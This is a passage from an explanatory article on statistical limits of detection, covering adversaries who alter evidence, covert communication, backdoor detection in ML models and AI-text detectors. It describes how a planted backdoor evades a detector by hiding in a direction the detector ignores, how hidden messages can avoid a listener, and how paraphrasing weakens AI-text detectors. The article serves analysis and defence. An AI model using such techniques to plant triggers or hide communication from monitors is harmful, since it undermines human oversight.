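He and colleagues also prove that changing the key's distribution cannot lower the limit, although it can make the detector simpler. Their optimal schemes assign keys to whole texts at once, but language models write one token at a time, so a working system needs an adapted version. The limit assumes that the text reaches the detector unaltered, but paraphrasing can weaken a watermark.

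## What if the sources are unknown or an opponent shapes the evidence?

So far we have treated P and Q as known distributions, but often we know only that each belongs to some family. For example, a doctor does not know how much a particular patient's tumour bleeds, and a teacher who suspects an essay may not know how that student usually writes. Hypotheses that cover a family of distributions are called composite, and a test for them has to work whichever members of the two families are the true sources. We can judge the test by its worst-case error sum, which is its highest FPR over the null family plus its highest FNR over the alternative family.

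If each source could be any member of a set, the inequality for two known sources applies to every pair with one source from each set. The worst-case sum of the two error rates is therefore at least one minus the total variation distance between the closest pair, but the lowest achievable sum can be much higher.

Suppose harmless cases produce a or b with equal probability, while the cases we want to catch come from one of two sources, one that always produces a and one that always produces b. The TV between the harmless distribution P and each source is 0.5. If we knew which source we faced, we could flag its letter, and the false alarm and miss rates would sum to 0.5.

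Without that knowledge, we have to choose φ(a) and φ(b), the probabilities of flagging each letter. The FPR is the average of the two. The worst-case FNR is one minus the smaller of the two, because the true source may produce only the letter that we flag less often. The average is never below the smaller probability, so the worst-case error sum is at least 1, which a test can achieve by ignoring the evidence.

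To see why, suppose a coin toss decides which of the two sources each harmful case comes from. Harmful cases as a group then produce a and b equally often, just as harmless cases do. A test that worked against both sources would also work against this mixture, which is identical to P.

A second draw from the same source helps. Harmful cases then produce aa or bb, while harmless cases produce all four pairs equally often. If we flag matching letters, we never miss a harmful case, and the false positive rate is 0.5.

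### The distance between mixtures

The convex hull of a family is the set of all mixtures of its members. A test's error rate on a mixture is a weighted average of its error rates on the members, so it is never higher than the rate on the worst member. Adding the mixtures to a family therefore leaves the worst-case errors unchanged. Since the two-source inequality applies to mixtures too,

worst-case error sum ≥ 1 − TV between the two hulls,

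where the TV between two hulls is the smallest TV between a mixture from one and a mixture from the other. In the example with a and b, it is 0.

Charles Kraft proved in 1955 that this bound is exact if some reference distribution gives probability zero only to events that have probability zero under every member of both families. He credited the result to Le Cam. The condition always holds if we can list the possible outcomes one by one. Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, point out that the condition fails for many families that statisticians use, such as the family of all distributions symmetric around zero.

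When the condition fails, the formula can be completely wrong. Suppose the harmless source always produces the same unknown number between 0 and 1, and the harmful source draws a number uniformly from that range. A mixture of fixed numbers puts all its probability on a list of points, and a uniform draw lands on that list with probability zero. The TV between the hulls is therefore 1, so according to the formula, a perfect test exists.

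No test of a single observation does better than chance. The worst-case FPR is the highest value of φ (or the limit its values approach), and the TPR is the average of φ, so the TPR cannot exceed the worst-case FPR. With two observations, a test that flags the case if the two numbers differ is perfect.

Larsson and colleagues show that, without any condition, the minimum worst-case error sum is exactly one minus the TV between enlarged hulls. They enlarge each hull by adding limits of mixtures, defined so that every test's error rates carry over to them. Some of these limits are not ordinary probability distributions. For example, the sources "always 1", "always 2", "always 3" and so on have a limit that gives probability zero to every finite set of numbers, although its total probability is 1. In the example of the unknown fixed number, the uniform distribution is itself a limit of mixtures,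 so the TV is 0 and the minimum error sum is 1.

They leave open whether a test that attains this minimum always exists, and suspect that sometimes none does. Kraft's version is enough for most practical guards, because evidence stored on a computer can take only finitely many values.

### Least favourable pairs

Sometimes we can avoid searching through mixtures by finding a least favourable pair. This is a pair of distributions, one from each family, whose best test has no higher error rates on any other member of the families. We can then solve the problem for these two distributions, and the answer holds for the whole families.

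In one of Larsson's examples, the evidence is a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose we know only that harmless cases average at most 0.2 and harmful ones at least 0.8. If we flag each case with a probability equal to its number, the FPR is the harmless average, which is at most 0.2, and the FNR is one minus the harmful average, which is also at most 0.2. The same reasoning applies to any two averages.

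The families include two sources that produce only 0s and 1s, with a 1 appearing 20% of the time under one and 80% under the other. The TV between them is 0.60, so no test can have a worst-case error sum below 0.40. These two are the least favourable pair. The best fixed threshold, 0.5, has a worst-case error sum of 0.80. Randomising lowers the worst-case sum here, although it never lowers the minimum error sum for two known sources.

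Peter Huber introduced this approach in a 1965 paper, which the survey *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) treats as the beginning of the field. He assumed that we know P and Q approximately, but that a small share of the cases from each source may follow any distribution. If that share is 10% in the four-score example, the least favourable pair is as follows.

| Score | P | Q | Likelihood ratio | Original ratio |
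|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.145 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.135 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.450 | 3.1 | 10 |

The worst contamination adds 4s to the harmless cases and 1s to the harmful ones, which raises the minimum error sum from 0.40 to 0.56. For a single score, the best test still flags 3s and 4s.

The two tests differ when we observe several scores. A case that scores 4, 2 and 2 has an original likelihood ratio of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the original test flags it. Huber's test limits how much any one score can count, which reduces the 10 to 3.1. The product is then 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.78, so Huber's test does not flag the case. The same pair is least favourable for any number of independent draws. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) includes this property in its definition.

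Huber and Volker Strassen found a general condition in 1973. Let v(A) be the highest probability that any member of a family gives to the event A. A least favourable pair exists if each family contains every distribution that stays at or below its v, and if

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B, along with some technical requirements. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives v for several families. For Huber's contamination with share ε, it is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε. For all distributions within a TV of ε from P, it is the smaller of P(A) + ε and 1.

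*Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) applies this result to economic models that do not determine a single distribution of outcomes. Least favourable pairs are usually hard to find for other kinds of family, but *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) solves an optimisation problem to compute them from data for one such kind.

### An opponent who changes the evidence

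The same mathematics applies when an opponent picks Q from a set of allowed distributions. The opponent can produce a mixture by choosing among them at random. In the first example, an opponent who tosses a coin to choose between a and b makes every test useless.

Suppose an opponent in the four-score example can lower each harmful case's score by at most one step. Harmless cases keep their scores. The opponent knows the guard's threshold and makes as many harmful cases pass as possible.

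| Scores flagged | FPR | FNR without opponent | FNR with opponent | Sum with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A guard that flags only 4s is now worse than useless, because the opponent turns every 4 into a 3. The other two thresholds each have an error sum of 0.70.

To see that no guard can do better, suppose the opponent lowers every 2, every 3, and three-fifths of the 4s by one step.

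| Score | P | Q before | Q after | Smaller of P and Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The TV has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, so every test has an error sum of at least 0.70 against this move. If the guard flags 3s and 4s, no allowed move raises the error sum above 0.70. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. The error sum is therefore 0.70 whichever side commits first.

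The opponent should not lower every score. If no harmful case scored 4, the guard would know that any case scoring 4 was harmless. The guard could then flag only 3s and get an error sum of 0.65.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of games where the opponent can change each piece of evidence by a limited amount. As in this example, the TV between the worst-case pair of distributions determines the lowest possible error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) also lets the opponent choose from a set of distributions, so finding the best attack on a given classifier is a linear optimisation problem.

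### Pairing cases that an opponent can make identical

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of cases, one from each source. If an opponent can turn both cases into the same evidence, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. So we should look for the coupling of P and Q that produces such pairs as often as possible. If D is the probability that a pair from this coupling cannot be made identical, then

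minimum error sum = 1 − D.

Mathematicians call D an optimal transport cost, which is the smallest average cost of moving one distribution onto the other. Here the cost of moving one case onto another is 0 if the opponent can make the two identical and 1 otherwise. With no opponent, the cost is 0 only for cases that are already identical, so D equals TV. The coupling argument is the same as in the proof of the original limit, except that the cases in a pair no longer have to match as long as the opponent can make them identical.

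In their setting, the opponent can change the cases from both sources, which is a stronger attack than the one in our game. If our opponent could also raise each harmless score by one step, we could pair all the cases so that the scores in each pair were at most two steps apart. The opponent could then make the scores in every pair identical, and the minimum error sum would be 1 instead of 0.70. The right version depends on whether the opponent controls the harmless cases. An opponent trying to get past a guard usually controls only the harmful cases, but one trying to overwhelm it with false alarms may try to control both.

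Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, give a simpler proof of the formula and the exact condition for the opponent to win completely. The opponent must be able to turn one whole distribution into the other without moving any single case further than the combined changes allowed to the two sources. In the four-score example, this requires moving some cases two steps. An opponent who could lower harmful scores by up to two steps could match P exactly by turning all the 1s, 2s and 3s into 1s and spreading the 4s over the other scores.

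They also show that limiting the change in each case restricts the opponent more than applying the same limit to the average change. In our game, the opponent's best move lowered scores by 0.75 steps on average. If only that average were limited, the opponent could lower some 4s to 1 and leave others unchanged, which would reduce the TV to 0.25 instead of 0.30.

Two guards with the same error rates can differ greatly in how well they withstand an opponent. Suppose one guard uses a single measurement that averages −2 for harmless cases and +2 for harmful ones. Another uses 100 independent measurements that each average −0.2 for harmless cases and +0.2 for harmful ones. Every measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and both guards have a minimum error sum of 0.046. If an opponent can shift every measurement by up to 0.2 for cases from both sources, the first guard's error sum rises to 0.072,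 but the second's rises to 1 because the opponent can erase the difference between the averages in every measurement. Bhagoji and colleagues derive this from their general formula for bell curves. They conclude that the best classifier can depend on how much the opponent can change, since it should ignore measurements where the opponent can erase the difference.

They also calculated the limit for real images, using 2,000 images from each of two classes in three standard collections, and compared it with the performance of neural networks trained to resist attacks. As larger changes to the images were allowed, the networks fell further behind the limit, and eventually the training stopped working. The gap was largest for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

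This comparison probably makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are. The limit applies only to those particular images, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs, so a calculation from samples tends to underestimate the error that an opponent can force. Two batches of essays seem to have a TV of 1 for the same reason.

### What limits imitation

If opponents could choose any distribution, they would choose P, and every guard would have an error sum of 1. But an opponent usually has to achieve something, and matching P exactly would prevent that. For example, a burglar who behaves exactly like an ordinary visitor leaves without stealing anything.

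Suppose a fraud succeeds only if it produces an event H that the guard can observe, such as a large transfer to a new account. If every worthwhile fraud produces H at least 90% of the time, and ordinary customers produce it 2% of the time, a guard that flags H has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of at most 10%. The TV is therefore at least 0.88, however well the fraudster imitates customers in other ways.

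The argument that imitation has a limit fails if the harm leaves no trace in the evidence. Someone who buys a kitchen knife to hurt somebody can leave the same receipt as a cook, so a guard that sees only receipts cannot tell them apart. The opponent may also reach the same end another way, such as by making many small transfers. To make the argument, we need to know both what the opponent must do and whether the guard can observe it.

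### Covert communication

Sometimes we sympathise with the person who wants the test to fail. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) imagine an undercover agent who wants to send messages to a journalist while a secret agent listens. Encryption would hide the content but might look suspicious, so the sender has to hide that there is a message at all.

The listener's null source is the noise that arrives when the sender is silent, and the alternative source is what arrives during a message. Letzepis (2018) notes in *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* that the listener's best possible error sum is one minus the TV between them. The sender wants to keep that sum close to 1 but can't imitate silence perfectly, because the journalist must still be able to read the message.

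Suppose the channel carries 0s and 1s, and silence means sending only 0s. Noise flips 20% of the symbols that reach the listener and 10% of those that reach the journalist. According to Letzepis's formula, the sender can include about 0.13√n ones in n uses of the channel and keep the listener's error sum at 0.90 or more. In a million uses, the sender can include about 130 ones. These raise the number of ones the listener receives by about 80 on average, while noise alone makes that number vary by about 400 in either direction.

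The share of ones has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n because a fixed share would eventually become detectable, just as enough tosses reveal the bias of a nearly fair coin.

For very long transmissions, each 1 in this example carries about 2.5 bits, so the sender can hide roughly 0.33√n bits in n channel uses. Researchers call this √n scaling the square root law. In a hundred million uses, the sender could hide about 3,000 bits, compared with about 53 million bits sent without hiding. Che and colleagues prove that no scheme in their model can do better than order √n. They also show that the sender and receiver need no shared secret if the listener's channel is noisier than the receiver's.

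The law depends on the listener knowing exactly how noisy the channel is. Suppose the listener's noise rate is fixed during the transmission, but is equally likely to be anything from 15% to 25%. The sender could then send a 1 in one use out of 70, at random times, and the listener's error sum would stay at 0.90 or more however long the transmission lasted, because the extra 1s the listener receives could also come from a noisier channel. In a million uses, that allows about 14,000 ones, compared with 130 when the listener knows the noise rate. Che and colleagues prove that under this kind of uncertainty, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n.

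### Differential privacy

People who publish statistics also want certain tests to fail. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results without revealing much about any one person. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets (those that differ in one person's record) and any event A, the probability of A under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

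If ε is 0, the two probabilities differ by at most δ, so the TV between the published results is at most δ. Any test that uses the results to tell which of the two datasets produced them then has an error sum of at least 1 − δ.

A survey might ask people whether they have used an illegal drug, and tell each person to toss a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The total variation distance between their answers is 0.5, so for any method of guessing from one person's answer whether they are a user, the false alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.5. The researchers can still estimate how many people use the drug, because the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 plus half the share of users.

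A limit δ on TV alone gives poor protection. A program that picks one of n people at random and publishes their complete record has a TV of at most 1/n between neighbouring datasets, but it exposes somebody every time. Setting δ far below 1/n would rule out this program, but would also make the results useless. We can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by changing at most n records, one at a time, so the TV between their results is at most nδ. With such a small δ, the distribution of results is almost the same whatever the data.

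Practitioners therefore usually choose a positive ε and a very small δ. When δ is 0, an observer's error sum is at least 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.54 when ε is 1.

### Backdoors in machine-learning models

An attacker who controls part of a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a model might recognise stop signs correctly except when they carry a certain sticker. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can detect backdoors without knowing what the attacker did.

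In their model, the attacker replaces some share of the training examples with examples from another distribution. The defender receives the trained model and some additional clean data. To prove impossibility, the researchers consider a stronger defender who has all the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. If this defender fails, the real one fails too, because it has less evidence.

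If the defender also knew the backdoor distribution, this would be a test between two known sources, and the usual total variation limit would apply. Pichler and colleagues assume only that the total variation distance between clean and backdoored examples is at least 1 − β, for some small β above zero. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an average error below 50%, however large the training set, because every detector is essentially useless for some allowed pair of distributions.

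Even when the TV is close to 1, meaning that the two distributions hardly overlap, a single example may provide no evidence to a tester who doesn't know one of them. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a million items, and backdoored examples are equally likely to be any of 1,000 of those items, which the attacker has secretly picked at random. The TV is 0.999, but a single example provides no evidence because every item is equally likely to be on the secret list. This is a larger version of the example with a and b.

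Suppose the training examples are either all clean or all backdoored. The evidence then comes from repeats. Ten backdoored examples contain a repeat only about 4% of the time, so the minimum error sum is about 0.96. With 100 examples, repeats are almost certain under the backdoor and rare without it, so flagging any set that contains a repeat lowers the error sum to about 0.01. The number of examples needed grows with the square root of the length of the secret list.

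Pichler and colleagues' bound for a finite number of possible examples grows in the same way. With β at 0.001 and an average error of 10%, a defender would need at least 10⁹⁴² training images for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about ten examples. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible with few enough possible examples and enough data.

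The result is much weaker than it appears from the MNIST figure. It applies to detectors that must work for every pair of distributions with a large enough TV, including clean distributions that look nothing like handwriting. Real digits make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and a defender can use that fact. The assumptions also don't require the backdoor to do anything, whereas a real attacker needs a trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Pichler and colleagues say detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack.

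They also construct a backdoor that does change a classifier's decisions while evading a particular detector. Each example has two measurements, but the detector uses only one weighted sum of them. The attacker replaces about half of 150 examples without changing the distribution of this sum, so the detector does not flag the data (p = 0.24). The replaced examples lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in the direction that the detector ignores. A detector that used both measurements would easily find them, so the attack succeeds because the attacker knows which summary the detector uses.

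The researchers also criticise how others evaluate backdoor detectors. They report that almost all published defences are tested only on models that contain backdoors, with no false positive rate for clean models. A detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

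## What does the limit say about detecting AI-written text?

A detector of AI-written text decides whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Here the null source P is the distribution of human text, the alternative source Q is the distribution of AI text, and the evidence is the finished text. In 2023, two groups applied the total variation limit to this problem and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder as language models improved. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection would almost always remain possible with enough text.

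### Do better models write more like people?

Sadasivan and colleagues start from the fact that a detector's true positive rate (TPR) cannot exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by more than TV. A detector can therefore catch 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text only if TV is at least 0.89. An AUROC of 0.90 is a much weaker requirement, since their bound on the AUROC allows it once TV reaches about 0.55.

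They then argue that TV will fall as language models improve. These models learn to write by predicting human text, so a better model's output should be closer to human text. If TV falls to 0, even the best detector can only guess.

Unlike the ceiling on TPR, which is a theorem, the fall in TV is a prediction, and the researchers ran two experiments to support it. In the first, they generated artificial data from a known distribution, trained neural networks of several sizes to imitate it, and calculated the exact TV between each network's output and the original. The TV was smaller for larger networks.

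The second experiment used real text, comparing web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. There are far too many possible texts to compare directly, so the researchers sorted the model's tokens into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced each token with its group's label. They then estimated the TV between the sequences of labels. The estimated TV fell with each increase in model size, at every sequence length they tried.

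The TV between such labels is only a lower bound on the TV between the texts, so it can fall while the true TV rises. Suppose the labels record only whether a word is common or rare, and we look at one word at a time. People choose a rare word 20% of the time, using 20 different rare words equally often. A small model chooses a rare word 10% of the time, using the same 20 equally often. A large model chooses a rare word 20% of the time, but always the same one.

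| | TV between labels | TV between words |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large model | 0 | 0.19 |

If everyone uses the common words in the same proportions, the large model is easier to detect, even though the labels make it look like a perfect imitator.

An early version of the paper also used a classifier to estimate TV for three GPT-3 models. This method also gives a lower bound. The trend was less clear, since the middle model had a higher estimated TV than the weakest one on web text.

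A more capable model is also probably not always a better imitator. Companies train a chatbot first to predict human text and then to give helpful answers, and the second step can give it habits that few people share. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested Binoculars, a free detector that compares how two language models rate a text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.43 on text from MPT, an older model without chat training.

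The perfect score shows that those ChatGPT texts hardly overlapped with human text, while the low score leaves open how much MPT's texts overlapped with it. The perfect scores call for caution because all of those in the study came from models that always chose the most likely next word, which makes text unusually predictable.

Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to imitate particular people. In 2023 they found that repeated paraphrasing by another model made the detectors of the time much less reliable.

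### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account that might be a bot. A single post may contain very little evidence, but we can usually collect many. If the posts are independent draws from one source, and each has a TV of δ, they prove that a number of posts on the order of

(1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − a))

is enough for the best detector to reach an AUROC of a. As we saw earlier, when δ is 0.1, an error sum of 0.10 takes between 22 and 459 draws, depending on how the two sources differ.

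This is compatible with the argument of Sadasivan and colleagues, as Schnell also notes. Sadasivan and colleagues examine what happens as TV shrinks for a fixed amount of text, while Chakraborty and colleagues examine what happens as the amount of text grows for a fixed TV. If a new model halved the TV of a single text, a detector might need up to four times as many texts. That may not matter much to someone investigating an account with thousands of posts, but a teacher with one essay cannot collect more samples.

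The theorem assumes that every text comes from the same source. If a student writes three essays and has a chatbot write the fourth, pooling them weakens the evidence of chatbot use, because a human wrote three of the four.

The first theorem also assumes that the texts are independent, but posts on the same topic tend to resemble each other. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for texts that fall into independent groups, with some dependence inside each group. It requires extra texts in proportion to the total dependence. If each new group adds as much dependence as the last, this requirement grows as fast as the number of texts we collect, so the theorem may never guarantee success. The guarantee is then weaker than it needs to be, since enough independent groups would eventually reveal the source.

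They also tested existing detectors on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The AUROC rose from about 50% to about 90% as the texts got longer, which supports the idea that longer texts contain more evidence. Two of their other results are less convincing.

In one experiment, researchers counted short runs of words in human and AI text and used the counts to estimate the AUROC of the best possible detector. It rose from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word runs. But they used only 500 passages from each source, and few six-word runs occur twice in so small a collection. Two batches of human passages would also look very different by this measure, just as two batches of essays from the same students seem to have a total variation of 1. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to the small sample.

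In the other, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. A second independent text cannot add that much evidence. The best detector's AUROC is the probability that it picks out the AI text from a pair containing one human and one AI text. Its probability of choosing wrongly is half the overlap between the distributions of "human first, AI second" and "AI first, human second" pairs. If its AUROC is 73%, its error is 27% and the overlap is 0.54. A second independent text from each source can lower the overlap to no less than 0.54², or about 0.29, so the error is still at least 14.6% and the AUROC at most about 85%.

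Most likely, then, the one-text classifier was far from the best possible, and the two-text version was a better detector for other reasons. The result is evidence that AI text was detectable, but it does not show how much a second text helps.

### What if every writer is different?

Both groups treat human writing as a single source. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language produce text from different distributions, and that AI text also varies with the model and the prompt. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that receives one essay and does not know how its author normally writes. The null hypothesis that the student wrote the essay is then composite, meaning that it covers many possible distributions instead of one.

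Suppose some students' essays are within a TV of 0.05 of AI essays. If a detector catches 80% of AI essays, it must also flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays, because its TPR can exceed its FPR for this group by at most 0.05. If they make up 10% of students, the average FPR is at least 7.5%, even if the detector never flags anyone else. A university that tested 10,000 honest essays would falsely flag at least 750 on average.

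The university could instead require a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. If even one student's writing had a total variation distance of 0.05 from AI output, the detector could then catch at most 6% of AI-written text.

Garland describes these inputs as illustrative. The arithmetic is correct, but a TV of 0.05 is extremely small. It means we could pair the student's essays with AI essays so that 95% of the pairs matched word for word. This is conceivable for a one-sentence answer, but very hard to believe for an essay of several hundred words.

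He argues that a TV below 0.1 is plausible for some students, but both of his reasons are mistaken. He credits Sadasivan and colleagues with estimating a TV of about 0.2 to 0.4 between human text in general and 300-token passages by GPT-3 models. Their GPT-3 estimates were for sequences of 25 to 100 tokens, and the 300-token passages belong to their paraphrasing experiments. A longer passage includes its first 100 tokens, so its TV can't be lower than theirs. The estimates also came from a classifier, so the true values could be well above them even for the short sequences.

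His other reason is that the TV between all students' pooled writing and AI text is an upper bound on the TV for students who write most like AI. But his appendix proves that the pooled TV is at most the average of the individual students' TVs, which doesn't imply that bound. For example, if one student always writes a, another always writes b, and the AI writes each letter half the time, the pooled TV is 0 but each student's TV is 0.5.

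This example also shows why Garland is right that diversity makes detection harder. A detector that does not know which student it is dealing with must flag honest work as often as AI work, although neither student writes like the AI. Garland proves the general result for any group of students:

average FPR in the group ≥ TPR − pooled TV.

For example, if the total variation distance between a group's pooled writing and AI text is 0.40, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must flag at least 40% of the group's honest work.

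To use this result, we need an upper limit on the pooled TV, but a classifier can only give us a lower limit. Garland recognises this and recommends that universities collect work they know to be human-written from each group of students, for each type of assignment, and measure the detector's FPR directly.

### Bad detectors and similar texts

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some groups unfairly comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two were flagged by none. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

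The essays that all the detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. AI text tends to be predictable too, but so is the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, according to Schnell, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording.

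A poor detector can fail even when TV is large. For example, one that flagged every essay containing the letter e would have an FPR of nearly 100% on any group of people. The 61% therefore does not show that many non-native speakers' writing overlaps with AI text, although Garland treats it as a sign of this overlap.

Schnell contrasts this study with one by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a postgraduate admissions test. Their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and they found no sign of bias against non-native speakers. If those results are right, the total variation between the two sets of essays must have been close to 1, even though many people were writing in a second language.

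The two studies used different essays, so we cannot be sure that a better detector would have cleared the TOEFL writers. Detectors trained on one type of essay may also fail on another. But the GRE result shows that non-native writing need not overlap much with AI text, which makes poor detectors a more likely explanation for the 61%.

A similar problem appears in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text. One free detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Its AUROC was 0.292, meaning it usually rated human passages as more AI-like than AI ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.708. By the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, TV must then be at least 0.24, so the scores contained some real evidence of authorship, but the detector used it in the wrong direction.

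Detectors trained on Kazakh text were good at ranking AI-written passages above human ones, but one still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. Those false alarms were partly due to the choice of threshold.

### What recent audits found

Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since 2023. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three of them with a free detector. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, they collected about 2,000 human-written passages, including news articles, novel excerpts, restaurant reviews and CVs. They then had four language models write similar passages.

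In one part of the study, the researchers set each detector's threshold to maximise TPR − FPR, which also minimises the error sum. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that both error rates of the best detector, Pangram, were almost zero on medium and long passages. They were generally below 1% on short passages, although Pangram missed 2% of the restaurant reviews written by one model. GPTZero and Originality.ai had FPRs of 1% or less on longer texts but did worse on very short ones.

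Jabarian and Imas also let a decision-maker cap one of the error rates. Of the detectors they tested, they found that only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the same study, adds that free alternatives flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written. Pangram flagged almost none of the same material, so the 78% cannot be due to overlap between human and AI text. A researcher who tested only the free tools might have concluded that the two were nearly impossible to tell apart.

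Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human text, on AI text from simple prompts, and on AI text from models given samples of an author's writing to imitate. The Decoder reports that the human text consisted of 495 passages by 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists, all from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. No detector missed more than 0.7% of the AI text from simple prompts, but the detectors missed considerably more of the imitations.

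*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked leading general-purpose language models to judge each text, and found that the best matched specialised detectors. Their false positive rates were near zero on 9,687 English documents known to have been written by people. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better models to lower the limit on detection, but better models can also serve as detectors that come closer to that limit.

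Detectors still make many false alarms on some kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web pages could have been AI-written. The two detectors both flagged 5,278 of the pages, or 0.3%, which is very close to the 5,422 we would expect if their false alarms were independent. For the expected number to be that high, at least one of the detectors must have flagged 5.5% or more of the pages.

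The two detectors can do better together on the same page if each detects things the other misses. The study found that they agreed on AI text more often than independent detectors would, so a flag from both is stronger evidence of AI writing than the product of their separate likelihood ratios would indicate.

### Changing human text as well as AI text

People often test a detector by altering AI text and checking whether the detector still catches it. Shill and Nandi argue that a fair test must also alter human text, because grammar checkers, file converters and websites change it too. They applied the same changes to both kinds of text and tested nine detectors on two collections, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human text.

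One change inserted invisible characters. The table gives the results for four of the detectors on the first collection. The third column compares altered AI text with unaltered human text, as earlier studies did. The fourth compares altered AI text with human text altered in the same way.

| Detector | AUROC, no changes | AUROC, AI text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human text flagged |
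|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% |

The detectors look almost perfect on the one-sided test because they were detecting the invisible characters, which also made them wrongly flag human-written text. On the second collection, log-likelihood and log-rank, two simple detectors that measure how predictable a text is, flagged all 1,440 altered human documents.

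The data-processing inequality implies that changing all the texts in the same way, whoever wrote them, cannot raise TV or the AUROC of the best detector. A test that changes only the AI text alters Q but not P, so it measures the distance between a different pair of sources, and we should distrust any gain in AUROC it shows. Shill and Nandi tried 162 combinations of a detector and a change. In 39 of them, the AUROC rose when they altered only the AI text, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. None remained significant when they altered the human text too.

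The inequality also shows that the low scores in the fourth column need not be permanent, because a change we can undo exactly leaves TV the same. Removing the invisible characters restored 97% of the documents perfectly, and the remaining 3% differed only in other characters that the cleaning step had standardised. The log-likelihood detector's FPR then fell from 98% back to 1%. But nobody can reliably undo synonym replacement, which made most of the detectors miss more AI text but did not increase false alarms.

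A single round of paraphrasing raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.85 to 0.94 in the one-sided test, but the share of AI text the detector caught at the 1% threshold fell from 74% to 68%. A university that wanted few false accusations would have found the detector less useful after paraphrasing, despite the higher AUROC.

Some detectors also did poorly on short texts. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, RADAR caught 74% of the AI texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts.

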